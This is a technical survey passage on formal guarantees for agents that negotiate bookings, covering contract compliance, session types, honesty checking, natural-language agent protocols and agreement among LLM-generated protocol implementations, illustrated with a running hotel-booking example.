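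This definition considers only the client's success. A traveler that leaves as soon as it has a booking reference complies with a hotel that sends the reference first and then waits for its money. The definition suits a company that wants to satisfy its customers, but not two strangers who each have something to lose. *On the realizability of contracts in dishonest systems* (Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino, 2012) therefore uses a symmetric version, in which a buyer must not finish while the seller is still owed a payment.

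### Finding a service that will do

An agent searching a registry rarely needs one exact contract. The subcontract relation determines which others are acceptable, and so does for published contracts what subtyping does for session types. In its strict form, $\sigma$ is a subcontract of $\tau$ if every client that complies with $\sigma$ also complies with $\tau$:

$$\sigma \sqsubseteq \tau \iff \text{for all } \rho, \text{ if } \rho \text{ complies with } \sigma \text{, then } \rho \text{ complies with } \tau$$

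A service that always replies can replace one that replies only sometimes, but not the other way around. The strict relation rules out too much, because it doesn't let a service add options. Castagna and colleagues give the example of a client that can pay by card or by bank transfer. It finds a service that accepts both, but the service's card procedure differs from the client's. If the client uses a bank transfer, everything works. If it tries the card first, it may get stuck halfway through the payment.

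Their solution is to accept the service but install a filter, a small program that blocks the card option. A filter has to keep track of the conversation. In another of their examples, a shop adds one-click ordering, which lets customers send "buy" directly after receiving the catalog. An old client written to work with several shops may already send "buy" at that point, but it has no code for what now follows. The filter blocks "buy" immediately after the catalog but allows it once the client has put something in its cart.

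An algorithm can decide whether this looser subcontract relation holds, and the comparison also produces the filter. The filter works equally well on either side of the connection, so a traveler can protect itself without asking the hotel to change anything. With the filter in place, the client either finishes successfully or keeps exchanging messages forever, which session types also allow.

### Compatibility that depends on a third party

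Compliance has to hold in every run. Interface automata, which de Alfaro and Henzinger introduced in 2001, use a more optimistic test. Two components are compatible if they work together in at least one environment. Henzinger's lecture slides *Interface-based Design 4* illustrate this with a program that delivers messages over an unreliable link. It tries at most twice, then reports "ok" or "fail". A second program uses it but has no code to handle "fail".

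The algorithm first combines the two programs' states, as in the hotel table. It marks each state in which one program sends a message that the other can't receive. In the example, this is the state where the first program reports "fail". It then marks every state from which the programs could reach a marked state by a step of their own, which the environment can't prevent, and repeats this until no more states qualify. If the starting state is still unmarked, the programs are compatible. The two in the example are compatible because the environment can avoid the error by acknowledging the first or second attempt.

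The check produces a condition that whatever the two programs connect to must meet, which could help agents that have yet to choose a third partner. For example, a traveler's agent with no code for "payment declined" is compatible with a hotel's agent provided the payment service never declines a card. The two could look for such a service, but no real card service could guarantee this, so the traveler's agent should write the missing code instead.

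Interface automata also don't catch the deadlock in the hotel example. In this theory, an error occurs when one party sends a message that the other can't accept, and in state 4 neither party is trying to send anything. Agents that use this test need a separate check for deadlock.

### Messages in queues

The comparison of the two hotel contracts treats sending and receiving as one joint step, but messages between agents usually wait in a queue until the receiver reads them. *Honesty by Typing* (Bartoletti, Scalas and colleagues, 2016) uses two-party session types as contracts and defines compliance to mean that the parties never deadlock and no message stays unread forever. The paper shows that a program can check compliance when the parties synchronize, because the state graph is finite and can be searched completely. But when the queues can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide compliance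 for every pair of contracts.

Their proof uses two contracts to simulate a computer, with the queue as its memory. One party reads the symbols that describe the computer's current state and sends back those that describe the next, while the other returns everything it receives. Two short contracts can therefore carry out any computation, so a general test for compliance would have to predict whether an arbitrary computation ever reaches a certain point, which no algorithm can do. Brand and Zafiropulo found the same difficulty in 1983 for finite-state machines connected by queues, and it recurs in asynchronous session subtyping.

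In practice the result reduces flexibility more than safety. Bartoletti and colleagues also prove that contracts which comply when the parties synchronize still comply when they use queues. Two agents can therefore run the simpler check and rely on a positive answer, though it will sometimes reject contracts that would have worked with queues. For example, the traveler's contract might be to send passport details and then read the hotel's terms, while the hotel's is to send its terms and then read the passport details. The simpler check reports a deadlock because both parties try to send first. With queues, both messages arrive and both parties finish.

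The theorem applies to session types, in which a party is either sending or receiving at any given point. The contracts of Castagna and colleagues also let a party be ready to do either, and the shortcut can fail for these contracts. Suppose the traveler can either send "accept" or receive "expired", whichever happens first. If the parties synchronize, only one of these can happen, and the contracts comply. Over a network, the two messages can cross. The traveler then sends its payment and waits for a booking reference, but the hotel has already closed the exchange, and its "expired" message is unread in the traveler's queue. The session-type version of the booking prevents this by having the hotel send an extra reply, either "confirmed" or "expired".

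### More than two agents

The number of combined states grows quickly with the number of parties. Three parties with six positions each have at most 216 combinations, which a computer can examine almost instantly. Ten such parties have up to $6^{10}$, or about 60 million.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of literature up to August 2026, discusses what this means for systems of AI agents. Checking a property of a single agent's model takes time polynomial in the model's size. For several models running together, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time. It is harder still to determine what a group of agents could bring about together, whatever the others do. If agents remember everything they have observed but can't see each other's internal state, no algorithm can decide this in general. According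 to the survey, these conditions are the realistic case for agents built on language models.

These are worst-case results, and they don't prevent checking a booking among three parties. They matter for large groups, where it would help to check each agent separately and combine the results. Dantas and colleagues found no study that offers a general method for doing this. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, two verified multi-agent systems, and both treated the whole system as a single automaton. Dantas and colleagues propose session types and contracts between agents as possible ways forward, and consider checking communication protocols a tractable part of the problem.

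For interfaces alone, such a method has existed for a long time. Henzinger states it as a principle of independent implementability. If interfaces $A$ and $B$ are compatible, and $A'$ and $B'$ refine them by the same rule as for subtypes, then $A'$ and $B'$ are compatible too. The hotel and the traveler can each develop their side without consulting the other. The principle applies to their finished programs as long as those programs refine the agreed interfaces, and nobody knows how to establish that for a language model.

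### Parties that may break their contracts

All the guarantees so far assume that each party follows its contract. Contract-oriented computing, a line of research by Bartoletti, Tuosto, Zunino and others, drops this assumption. A party advertises its contract, and when a broker finds another contract that complies with it, the broker opens a session between the two parties. Either party may then violate its contract, by mistake or on purpose. The software that connects them can monitor the session and penalize violations, for example with a fine or a lower reputation score.

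The broker can handle more than two parties. Lange and Scalas (2013) describe a version that starts a session as soon as a set of contracts can be combined into a choreography, a description of the whole conversation like a global type. The number of participants need not be known beforehand. The broker builds the global description from the individual ones, which is the reverse of projection. A traveler, a hotel and a payment service that had never interacted could then obtain the global type that a designer had to write in the earlier example.

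To assign blame, Bartoletti and colleagues call a party culpable when its contract requires it to act next, or when it has no way to handle a legitimate action by the other party. They prove that if two contracts comply, then at every moment either both parties have reached a successful end or at least one is culpable. An outside judge can therefore always determine who is holding up the exchange. A culpable party can always clear itself by taking at most two actions.

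"Culpable" is a strong word for this, because it applies equally to a hotel that will send the booking reference in ten seconds and one that never will. A judge needs deadlines to distinguish the two. Podda used contracts with time limits to build middleware that connects services at runtime and monitors them for violations.

In this theory, a party is honest if its program fulfills every contract it advertises, whatever the other parties do. *Honesty by Typing* gives an example of how a well-meaning developer can still write a dishonest program. An online store sells bananas for 1 euro when it has them in stock. Otherwise, it orders them from a distributor for 2 euros and quotes the customer 3. The store's contract with the customer allows cancellation after the price is shown, and its contract with the distributor requires the store to pay or cancel. But the programmer forgot to write the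 code that passes a customer's cancellation on to the distributor.

An attacker can order out-of-stock bananas from a store and then cancel without breaking any contract. The cancellation leaves the store's distributor without an answer, so the middleware lowers the store's reputation. The attacker can repeat this until nobody will open a session with the store. Such bugs are easy to write because the programmer has to foresee every way in which every partner might fail. An agent that waits for an airline to confirm a seat before it answers a hotel is dishonest in the same technical sense, because it breaks its promise to the hotel if the airline never replies.

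### What a proof of honesty can cover

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it is honest. Honesty has to hold with every possible combination of other parties, and there are infinitely many of these. The program can also have infinitely many states, since it can keep opening new sessions and starting new tasks. Bartoletti and colleagues prove the result by reduction from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computation ever stops. Roughly, one can write a program that runs some computation and breaks a promise only if the computation stops, so a general test for honesty would also solve the halting problem. *On the Decidability of Honesty and of Its Variants* (Bartoletti and Zunino, 2016) shows that whether honesty is decidable depends on what one assumes about the environment, and identifies conditions under which some forms of honesty are decidable.

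A developer can still prove that a particular program is honest. *Honesty by Typing* gives a type system that simplifies the program one channel at a time. For the hotel's channel, it keeps the messages to and from the hotel and replaces actions on other channels with steps that may never finish. It represents the hotel only by what the contract allows the hotel to do, so one simplified partner replaces infinitely many possible ones. An algorithm can then check whether the program always fulfills its contract. Every program that passes is honest in all contexts, even with malicious partners, and with or without queues.

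The check rejects some honest programs, as any such check must. *Verifiable abstractions for contract-oriented systems* (Bartoletti, Murgia and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier method that ignores the values in messages and then searches the remaining states. The type system can handle more programs than that method, including some that keep starting parallel tasks.

### Whether this already solves the problem

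One could argue from these results that agents that negotiate at runtime present no new problem, because the theory was designed for parties that have never met. A developer can prove a program honest before it interacts with any other program, and a broker can then find it a partner with a compliant contract. If both programs are honest, neither will get stuck, and nobody has to write an interface for that pair.

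The argument is correct for programs that satisfy its assumptions, but agents mostly don't. For one thing, they don't publish formal contracts, because A2A, MCP and Agora don't include them. A model could translate an Agora document into a contract, but the result may be well formed and still wrong. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o turned descriptions into formal planning problems. Its answers were syntactically valid 96.1 percent of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8 percent of the time, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2 percent. In a separate test with formulas about the order of events, accuracy was 44.4 percent, or 86.11 percent when the model could ask the user to clarify. Current models probably do much better than one from 2024, and a contract for a hotel booking is simpler than many planning problems. But a compliance check can't detect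 a bad translation, because it tests only whether the two contracts fit together, not whether they match what their owners meant.

The check also compares messages by name. If the hotel's contract has "confirmation number" where the traveler's has "reference", it reports a mismatch, although a person would see that the two terms mean the same thing. It reports a match if both contracts have "quote", even if the two sides mean different prices. Castagna and colleagues could assume that a registry's users shared a vocabulary, but strangers have to agree on one before running the check.

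The largest gap is between a contract and what its owner does. Checking two interfaces against each other takes linear or quadratic time, according to Henzinger, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a piece of code conforms to its interface. Tools can often check this anyway, and one that he presents, BLAST, can analyze C programs of more than 100,000 lines. But such a tool needs the code, and the traveler doesn't have the hotel's. Even the hotel's developer can use one only if the program limits its language model to making choices within ordinary code.

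A traveler can therefore have proof that its own program will never be at fault, and before they begin, both sides can confirm that their contracts comply. Only the hotel, or an inspector with access to its code, can check that the hotel is honest. If the hotel takes the payment and sends nothing, a judge can use the theory to establish that the hotel is culpable, but this does not get the traveler a room.

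## What is lost when messages have no fixed form

A compliance check needs two formal contracts, and a type checker needs a session type. Agents that write to each other in ordinary English have neither. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (2025), the standard for such exchanges, specifies the format of a message but leaves the receiver to interpret the text. Each message has three required fields. For a message in English, these mark the content as text, give the language, and hold the text itself. An agent must answer an initial request and return certain tokens unchanged so that both sides can tell which conversation a message belongs to. It does not have to ask about an unclear message or confirm what it has understood.

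Suppose a hotel's agent in Paris quotes a price for a room. The agent of a traveler in San Francisco replies, "Please hold the room until Friday," and the hotel's agent agrees. Two people on the telephone might well end the conversation there.

### What happens to each guarantee

English has no finite list of messages, so no program can have code ready for each one. The guarantee of well-formed messages still holds in a trivial sense, since a language model can produce some reply to any text, but the receiver can no longer reject a message for leaving something out. The hotel's answer, for example, doesn't repeat the price. If the traveler's program needs a price for its records, the model will take one from elsewhere, perhaps the original quote or an advertisement on the hotel's website. If a schema had required a price field, the program would have rejected the message.

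The guarantee of order depends on each message being exactly one step of the protocol, but one English message can contain several steps, or half of one. If the traveler's agent adds "card details below", the hotel may charge the card at once, although the traveler meant the details only as security. The hotel would think the payment followed an acceptance, while the traveler would think nobody had accepted anything yet. A rule about order can't resolve the dispute, because they disagree about which steps have taken place.

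The two programs may also be in different branches, because English has no labels that both must read the same way. "Please hold the room" could mean that the traveler accepts and will pay later, in which case the traveler may owe a fee for not turning up. It could also be a request to keep the quote open while the traveler decides, in which case only the hotel is committed.

"Until Friday" is also ambiguous. A data type for deadlines would require the sender to give an exact time, but the English phrase has at least four readings, because it may or may not include Friday, and Friday may be in Paris time or San Francisco time, which is nine hours behind. If the hotel ends the hold when Friday begins in Paris, and the traveler expects it to last until Friday ends in San Francisco, their deadlines are 24 + 9 = 33 hours apart.

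Progress requires both programs to correctly track whose turn it is. After agreeing to the hold, the hotel's agent may wait for a payment while the traveler's agent waits for a payment link. This deadlock is less final than one between ordinary programs, because an agent with a timer can ask what the other side is waiting for. But nobody can prove that the question will help, or that the agents will ever stop replying to each other.

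Finally, suppose the hotel sells the room on Friday morning. If a formal contract defined what each side had promised, a judge could assign fault. But here both sides may have done exactly what they thought they had promised, so even with a complete transcript, the judge has to choose an interpretation.

| Guarantee | Assumption that English breaks | Failure in the hotel booking | What a fixed form would still leave open |
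|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed messages | The list of possible messages is finite | The hotel confirms without a price, and the traveler's program fills one in | Whether the price includes tax |
| Order | Each message is exactly one step | The hotel charges a card that the traveler gave as security | Whether "paid" means that money has moved |
| Agreement on the branch | Both sides read each choice as the same label | The hotel records a booking while the traveler is still deciding | What "accept" commits each side to |
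| Data types | Each value has one exact form | The two deadlines are 33 hours apart | Whether "the room" is one particular room or any of that kind |
| Progress | Both sides know who sends next | The hotel waits for money, the traveler for a link | Whether the other program follows the protocol |
| Assignment of fault | The contract determines who owes what | Each side keeps the promise it thinks it made | Whether the hotel kept a room free |

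### Form and meaning

A schema for each message and a session type for the whole exchange would prevent the failures in the third column, provided that both programs follow them. Agents that use free language therefore give up guarantees about form. The last column mostly concerns meaning and what happens outside the exchange, which no schema ever guaranteed.

If the hotel adds an "expires at" field that requires a time zone, a machine can check what used to require interpretation. But the word "expires" still has to be interpreted. One hotel may release the room at that moment, and another may keep the room but raise the price.

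*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a JSON request. It has a sender, a receiver, a task called "book_flight" and the sentence "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday." Every field is valid, but the request doesn't make clear which airport or which Tuesday the sender means. The receiver can guess, ask the sender or refuse the request.

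Their remedy is an extra software layer in which agents first select a shared vocabulary for the task. The vocabulary for flights requires an origin code, a destination code and a date, and the software asks about anything it can't fill in. In their worked example, it asks about New York but turns "next Tuesday" into 4 November 2025 without asking, although they had just listed that phrase as a possible cause of a wrong booking. A schema can't catch this kind of error, because a date for the wrong Tuesday is still a valid date.

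Most current protocols leave developers to build their own mechanisms for clarifying messages, maintaining a shared context and verifying interpretations. According to a survey by Yuan and colleagues, MCP has none of these mechanisms. A2A, Agora and a smaller protocol called PXP are among the few with fairly explicit support for them. With other protocols, developers put the missing mechanisms into prompts and wrappers, which makes it harder to connect software from different developers.

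### An earlier attempt to define meaning

Computer scientists had this dispute once before, about an earlier generation of agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, or FIPA, was an association of companies and universities that standardized a language for them. Its messages had fixed types such as "agree" and "refuse", and each type had a formal definition based on the sender's beliefs and intentions. FIPA (2002) defines "agree" as informing the receiver of an intention. In slightly shortened notation:

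$$\langle i, \text{agree}(j, a, \varphi)\rangle \equiv \langle i, \text{inform}(j, \alpha)\rangle \quad\text{where}\quad \alpha = I_i\,\text{Done}(a, \varphi)$$

$$\text{precondition:}\quad B_i\,\alpha \;\wedge\; \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\,\alpha \vee \mathit{Uif}_j\,\alpha)$$

Let $i$ be the hotel's agent, $j$ the traveler's agent, $a$ the act of holding the room and $\varphi$ any condition attached to it. $\alpha$ is the statement that the hotel's agent intends to hold the room under that condition. The first half of the precondition requires the hotel's agent to believe $\alpha$. The second half requires that it not believe the traveler's agent already has a view on $\alpha$, whether certain or uncertain. So if the hotel's agent sends the same "agree" twice, believing that the first convinced the traveler's agent, the second violates the standard.

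These definitions were binding on any agent that used the message types, but nobody could tell whether an agent obeyed them. Wooldridge (1998), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, looked for definitions that would let an independent observer determine whether a program conforms. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explained that checking a message's syntax is trivial, but checking conformity to the definitions is hard because they refer to beliefs and intentions, which nobody knew how to attribute to a program.

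Wooldridge's solution was to replace belief with a kind of knowledge that depends only on the states of programs:

$$g \models K_i\,\varphi \iff g' \models \varphi \text{ for every } g' \text{ with } g \sim_i g'$$

Here $g$ is a state of the whole system, and $g \sim_i g'$ means that program $i$ is at the same point in its code, with the same memory, in both states. A hotel's program knows that a room is free if the room is free in every possible system state where the program would be at its present point with its present memory. Wooldridge also added messages for promises, which FIPA's language lacked at the time. With one of them, "refrain", a program guarantees not to do something until a condition becomes true. For example, the hotel's program could promise not to sell the room until Friday has ended in Paris. Checking such a promise then means proving that the program keeps it, which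 is an ordinary kind of proof about a program, though a difficult one.

In principle the definition also covers a language model, whose memory includes the text it is working on. If ordinary code has just looked up the room in the reservation system and added the result to that text, the hotel's agent knows that the room is free, as long as the system is accurate. If the model writes "the room is free" without a lookup, the agent doesn't know it, because the model could have written the same text when the hotel was full. An inspector would need access to the hotel's software to tell the two cases apart.

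Munindar Singh, another critic of FIPA's approach, proposed in 1998 that messages be defined by the public commitments they create, without reference to anything inside the program. He argues in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages* that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents from different builders. A bidder at an auction owes the price even if she never intended to pay. Similarly, a seller's quote could commit the seller to that price if the buyer replies within a stated period. Anyone with a record of the messages can check whether the seller then asked for more, and neither side has to reveal its code.

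Singh's approach suits language models better than FIPA's. A model can write "we fully intend to hold your room" even if nothing in the hotel's system will hold it, so the sentence is weak evidence of an intention, if a model has intentions at all. A commitment doesn't require an intention, but it does require a rule, known to both sides, for which message creates which commitment. Singh expected communities of designers to publish such rules for each kind of business. Two agents that have only the words "hold the room until Friday" have no such rule, so an observer can read every message and still not know what the hotel has committed to do.

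FIPA's messages had a field for naming the vocabulary in use. According to Fleming and colleagues, the field was only a label, and agents with different vocabularies had no procedure for reconciling them.

### How precise careful prose can be

Agents could try to avoid such problems by writing more carefully. Engineers have done this for decades in internet standards, mostly in English, and the standards show how hard it is. *Semi-Automated Protocol Disambiguation and Code Generation* (Yen, Lévai and colleagues, 2021) presents SAGE, a system that turns the sentences of a standard into code. When SAGE finds a sentence that has several possible readings or omits something necessary, a person rewrites it and runs the system again.

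SAGE was tested on ICMP, the protocol computers use to report network errors and the basis of the "ping" command. It found five ambiguities and six places where the text didn't specify enough. After people fixed all eleven, the generated code worked perfectly with Linux's implementations.

This result partly supports both sides. English can evidently be precise enough to produce working code, at least for a fairly simple protocol. But a standard that engineers had relied on for decades still had eleven gaps that people had to close. SAGE may have missed others, because it handles self-contained sentences but needs a further mechanism for those whose meaning depends on information elsewhere (Yen, 2022, *Why protocol specifications don't always work*). Engineers can also find gaps over the years by running their programs against each other, while agents that wrote their document a minute ago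 have only the text.

### The case for natural language

*Use of Natural Language for Agent Communication* (Verma, Bertino and colleagues, 2026), an NLIP proposal to the body that maintains the internet's standards, argues that fixed message forms cause more trouble than they prevent. It gives the example of an agent that registers its network address with a directory. The agent stores the address as a host name and a port number, while the directory stores it as a web address. With a fixed interface, changing the directory's format means changing every agent that uses it. If the agent instead writes "I am running on host hostname on port 1430", a model at the directory can convert the sentence to whatever format the directory uses, so the agents don't have to change when the format does.

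They compare this to an old solution in networking. Some computers store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from others, so programs convert numbers to a common order before sending them and to the receiving computer's order on arrival. English would serve as the common order, and language models would do the conversion.

*The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to whole networks. Different organizations change their agents, tools and vocabularies at different times, and even a small change on one side can break communication unless somebody manages every version. A2A's move to version 1.0, which broke old clients, is a good example of this.

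Natural language also lets agents report unforeseen outcomes in a way the formal methods can't match. The payment service can write in English that the bank declined the card, even if no designer foresaw that outcome, and the hotel's model will probably do something sensible.

NLIP's supporters have proposed ways to catch or prevent misunderstandings. Verma and colleagues recommend that the directory send back a description of what it has recorded, so that the agent can check it against its own data and notice missing or incorrect fields. Xing and colleagues warn of "semantic drift", in which a term loses its specialized meaning as it passes between systems. They suggest attaching structured data, references to shared vocabularies and local validation rules. For instance, an NLIP label can distinguish a journey's pick-up point from its drop-off point.

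With these safeguards, much of the structure returns. Xing and colleagues write that NLIP "does not replace schemas, ontologies, or domain models". Verma and colleagues would still have a standards body define the exact content of each exchange, such as which facts a registration must contain, and leave only the format free. This division of labor is reasonable, but it requires somebody to settle the meaning in advance, which nobody has done when two agents invent a new kind of exchange.

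The published comparison of NLIP with A2A doesn't address meaning. Xing and colleagues report that NLIP was 8.4 to 9.6 times faster than A2A's standard software in a light coordination task on two machines. They measured the time it took to create a message, connect and send it, but not the time the models needed to interpret it.

### What clarification can and cannot do

Fleming and colleagues did measure misunderstanding. They gave models ambiguous requests and compared three ways of handling them: guessing, letting the model decide whether to ask a question in ordinary language, and using their protocol, which checks each field and queries the unclear ones. One set of requests was flight bookings that left the choice among eight airlines open. The other was general-knowledge questions with more than one valid reading. The figures are the percentages of ambiguous requests that each model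 got right.

| Model and task | Guess | Ask in ordinary language | Check each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, flights | 0 | 67 | 72 |
| Gemma, flights | 16 | 75 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet, questions | 35 | 44 | 52 |
| Gemma, questions | 25 | 28 | 38 |

It clearly helps to ask, and asking accounts for almost all of Claude Sonnet's improvement on flights. However, the set had only 57 ambiguous bookings, so the gap between 67 and 72 percent is about three bookings, and Fleming and colleagues ran each test once. The conditions also favored asking, because a program with the correct answers responded to every query. Even so, Claude Sonnet got about a third of the ambiguous bookings wrong after it had the chance to ask. They cite Claude Sonnet 4.6, which dates from February 2026, and current models probably do better.

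Asking for clarification falls short when the model doesn't notice the ambiguity. Claude Sonnet easily noticed a missing airline but usually missed a second meaning in a question. It used 2.93 model calls per request on the ambiguous flights, so it nearly always asked. On the ambiguous questions it used 1.10. A clarifying question takes at least one extra call, so the model can have asked about at most roughly a tenth of them, although every one had several readings.

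Their own protocol has a similar limit. When they removed the list of possible values, accuracy on the ambiguous flights stayed at 72 percent. On a sample of the ambiguous questions, however, it fell from 51 to 35 percent, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. A schema helped the model detect a second meaning only when someone had listed the meanings beforehand.

"Hold the room until Friday" is more like the questions than the flights. The message seems complete and each agent has a plausible reading of it, so neither has a reason to ask for clarification. Sending back a description may not help. The hotel's model records the start of Friday in Paris and reports that it will hold the room "until Friday". The traveler's model converts this to the end of Friday in San Francisco, which matches its own record, and approves. The check would work if the hotel sent back the exact time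 and time zone, but then it would be sending what a schema requires.

Better models and better questions can make such cases rarer. Suppose they reduce misunderstandings to 1 percent of messages, and that the errors are independent. A completed booking has five messages, so the chance that it contains no misunderstanding is

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951,$$

and about 490 of every 10,000 bookings contain at least one. A traveler might reasonably accept a much lower rate than this, as people do when they book by telephone. But no error rate above zero amounts to a behavioral guarantee. What remains is a conditional guarantee. If both programs pass the type check and use models only to interpret the messages, they cannot deadlock in any run in which both models read every choice correctly. The guarantee doesn't cover the other runs, and neither program can tell from its own side which sort of run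 it is in.

An NLIP message can carry structured data alongside its text, so the hotel could send a friendly sentence together with an exact deadline that a machine can check. The standard doesn't specify which takes precedence if the two conflict.

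## When each agent writes its own code from the same agreed text

Agora and the Agent Network Protocol let agents negotiate a protocol document and then run ordinary code, so they don't have to interpret every message from scratch. If the hashes of their copies match, both agents have the same text. But each agent has its own model write the code, and two models can turn the same text into programs that behave differently.

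Suppose the document for a hotel booking contains the sentence "A quote is valid for 24 hours, and the hotel rejects a late acceptance." The hotel's program starts the clock when it sends the quote and checks the time when an acceptance arrives. The traveler's program starts the clock when it receives the quote and checks the time when it sends the acceptance. The traveler's program never sends a late acceptance by its own clock, so the model that wrote it included no code to handle a rejection. Both programs follow the sentence, and nearly every booking works. But if the traveler's program accepts in the last second of its 24 hours, the hotel sends a rejection that the traveler's program can't process.

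The programs can also differ when the text is clear, because models make mistakes and may write different code each time they read the same document.

### DelftClaw

*Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured how often such programs agree. It presents DelftClaw, a peer-to-peer channel on which agents send each other protocols as documents. Each document follows a template of eight sections covering, among other things, the messages, the data a program keeps between messages, and error handling. The last section contains worked examples that pair an input with the output a correct program must produce. Examples are optional in Agora's documents.

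An agent that receives a document checks that the required sections are present and computes a hash, which serves as the protocol's name. It then asks a model to write the program in a small subset of Python that has no access to files, the network or other processes. This restriction limits what code from a hostile document could do, although Emilov didn't test whether such code could escape it. Finally, the agent runs the worked examples and adopts the program only if every example gives the promised output. Otherwise it discards the code, and the agents go back to plain messages.

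Emilov's simplest protocol, echo, shows how little the examples may cover. One agent sends a text, and the other returns it with an exclamation mark added. One of the document's four examples requires a request containing "hi" to be encoded as the bytes 00 02 68 69, where the first two bytes give the length and the other two the letters. Another gives the bytes for a reply containing "hi!". But no example requires a program that receives "hi" to answer "hi!". That rule appears only in an English sentence, so a program that returned the text unchanged would pass all four examples.

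### How often the programs agreed

Emilov began with four protocols (echo, content, payment and file transfer), each with a document and a reference program written by hand. Three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) each wrote ten programs per document at each of three randomness settings, for a total of 360. Emilov ran these programs as connected nodes, first through a normal exchange and then with inputs at the limits of what they should handle, and compared the results with those of the reference programs.

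All 360 programs passed their worked examples and matched the documented behavior. They often stored extra details or used different internal names, so only the echo programs always kept the same data as the reference. This doesn't affect the exchange, because the agents don't send each other their stored records.

In the second experiment, the models also wrote the 720 documents, either designing a protocol from scratch or extending an existing one. For each document, the model that wrote it produced two programs and a different model produced a third, making 2,160 programs. Between 84 and 89 percent of the programs passed their examples, depending on the model and the randomness setting. The table gives the percentage of pairs of programs that behaved the same way.

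| Protocol | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96 | 84 |
| Content | 86 | 76 |
| Payment | 92 | 92 |
| File transfer | 79 | 24 |

Emilov concludes that a community using a single model is safe, while one with several models should expect trouble with the hardest protocols. "Safe" is too strong, because 4 to 21 percent of pairs disagreed even with a single model. Strangers also can't count on having the same model, so the right-hand column is more relevant to them. For file transfer, about three quarters of the pairs in that column behaved differently, although both programs came from the same document.

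These percentages cover only programs that passed their examples. That made no difference in the first experiment, where every program passed, but in the second it excluded 11 to 16 percent. If each agent's program passes 87 percent of the time and the failures are independent, both pass in only

$$0.87^2 \approx 0.76$$

of cases. If the same bad documents cause both agents to fail, the figure is closer to 87 percent. The remaining pairs return to plain messages unless they try again.

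The perfect score in the first experiment also needs qualification. Between 3 and 70 percent of pairs of programs written from the same document had different source code, depending on the protocol and the randomness setting. Emilov takes this as evidence that different programs converged on the same behavior, but the other 30 to 97 percent of pairs were identical character for character, and identical programs naturally behave alike. Emilov also wrote the test scenarios, so they cover only problems that one person anticipated. All three models come from Anthropic, and models from different companies may agree less often.

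### Where the text leaves a choice

DelftClaw's documents define the bytes of each message in a table and the response to it in prose. Agreement on the bytes was nearly complete, and the programs differed mainly in how they responded. Mobile networks have the same problem. The 5G standards define message formats in a formal notation and describe in English what a device should do with each message. Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, looked for valid messages whose handling the text leaves open. Let $\Delta(s,m)$ be the set of next states that a standard allows when a device in state $s$ receives message $m$. The standard settles the case only if

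$$|\Delta(s,m)| = 1.$$

The text has a gap if the set is empty and a fork if the set has two or more members. The 24-hour rule for hotel quotes is a fork. The same document has a gap if it has no rule for a payment that arrives after the hotel has closed the exchange.

Dang and colleagues used language models to search 36 procedures and found 197 possible gaps and forks. Two experts or a review of existing code supported 185 of them. In 60 cases, two independently written 5G implementations behaved differently. For example, a network can order a base station to end a list of a phone's data sessions, which may include one that has already ended. One implementation skips that session and ends the rest, while the other rejects the order and disconnects the phone entirely. Both conform because the standard has no rule for this case.

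Dang and colleagues also found servers behaving differently in the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Its standard requires a server to raise a serial number after an update but doesn't specify the amount. After one update with three changes, two servers raised the number by one and another raised it by three.

Two agents could run a similar search on their own document before they write any code. Dang and colleagues' search cost 8 to 38 cents per finding and took half a minute to two minutes. That is affordable for a protocol the agents will use often, but the search may not find every gap. When three models searched the same procedures, all three found only 5 to 17 percent of the gaps.

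### What passing the examples proves

The payment and file-transfer documents contain eight worked examples each. Suppose these were independent random samples of the inputs that the program will meet in use. A program that fails on a fraction $p$ of such inputs passes all eight with probability $(1-p)^8$. The highest failure rate that eight passes leave open at 95 percent confidence is therefore given by

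$$(1-p)^8 = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31.$$

A program that fails on 31 percent of inputs has a one-in-twenty chance of passing every test. Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a thousand would take 2,995 passes in a row.

The examples in a document don't justify even the 31 percent figure, because somebody chose them. Pizza and Strigini distinguish operational testing, which uses each input as often as it occurs in practice, from debug testing, which looks for inputs likely to cause failure. Debug testing may expose more faults, but the number of passes can't be used to estimate a failure rate. The examples in a protocol document may be neither typical nor difficult, and the model can also read the expected answers when it writes the code.

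Testers usually also assume that their tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how to do without this assumption by including doubts about it in the calculation. The method still needs data from operational testing, which two agents with a brand-new protocol don't have.

### When a finite set of tests is enough

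A behavioral guarantee has to cover every run, and no finite set of tests can provide one if nothing else is known about the program. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) prove this in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, a program can behave correctly for $N$ inputs and fail on the next. Testers therefore need to assume something about the program, usually a limit on its number of states.

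With such a limit, tests can establish correct behavior in runs of any length. The standard technique is the W-method, which Vasilevskii and Chow devised independently. Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, write its set of tests as

$$T = C \cdot \Sigma^{\le k+1} \cdot W.$$

Each test begins with a sequence from $C$, which brings the program to one of its intended states. Up to $k+1$ arbitrary inputs follow, and then a sequence from $W$ reveals the state the program has reached. If a program passes every test and has at most $k$ more states than the specification, it behaves as specified on every sequence of inputs.

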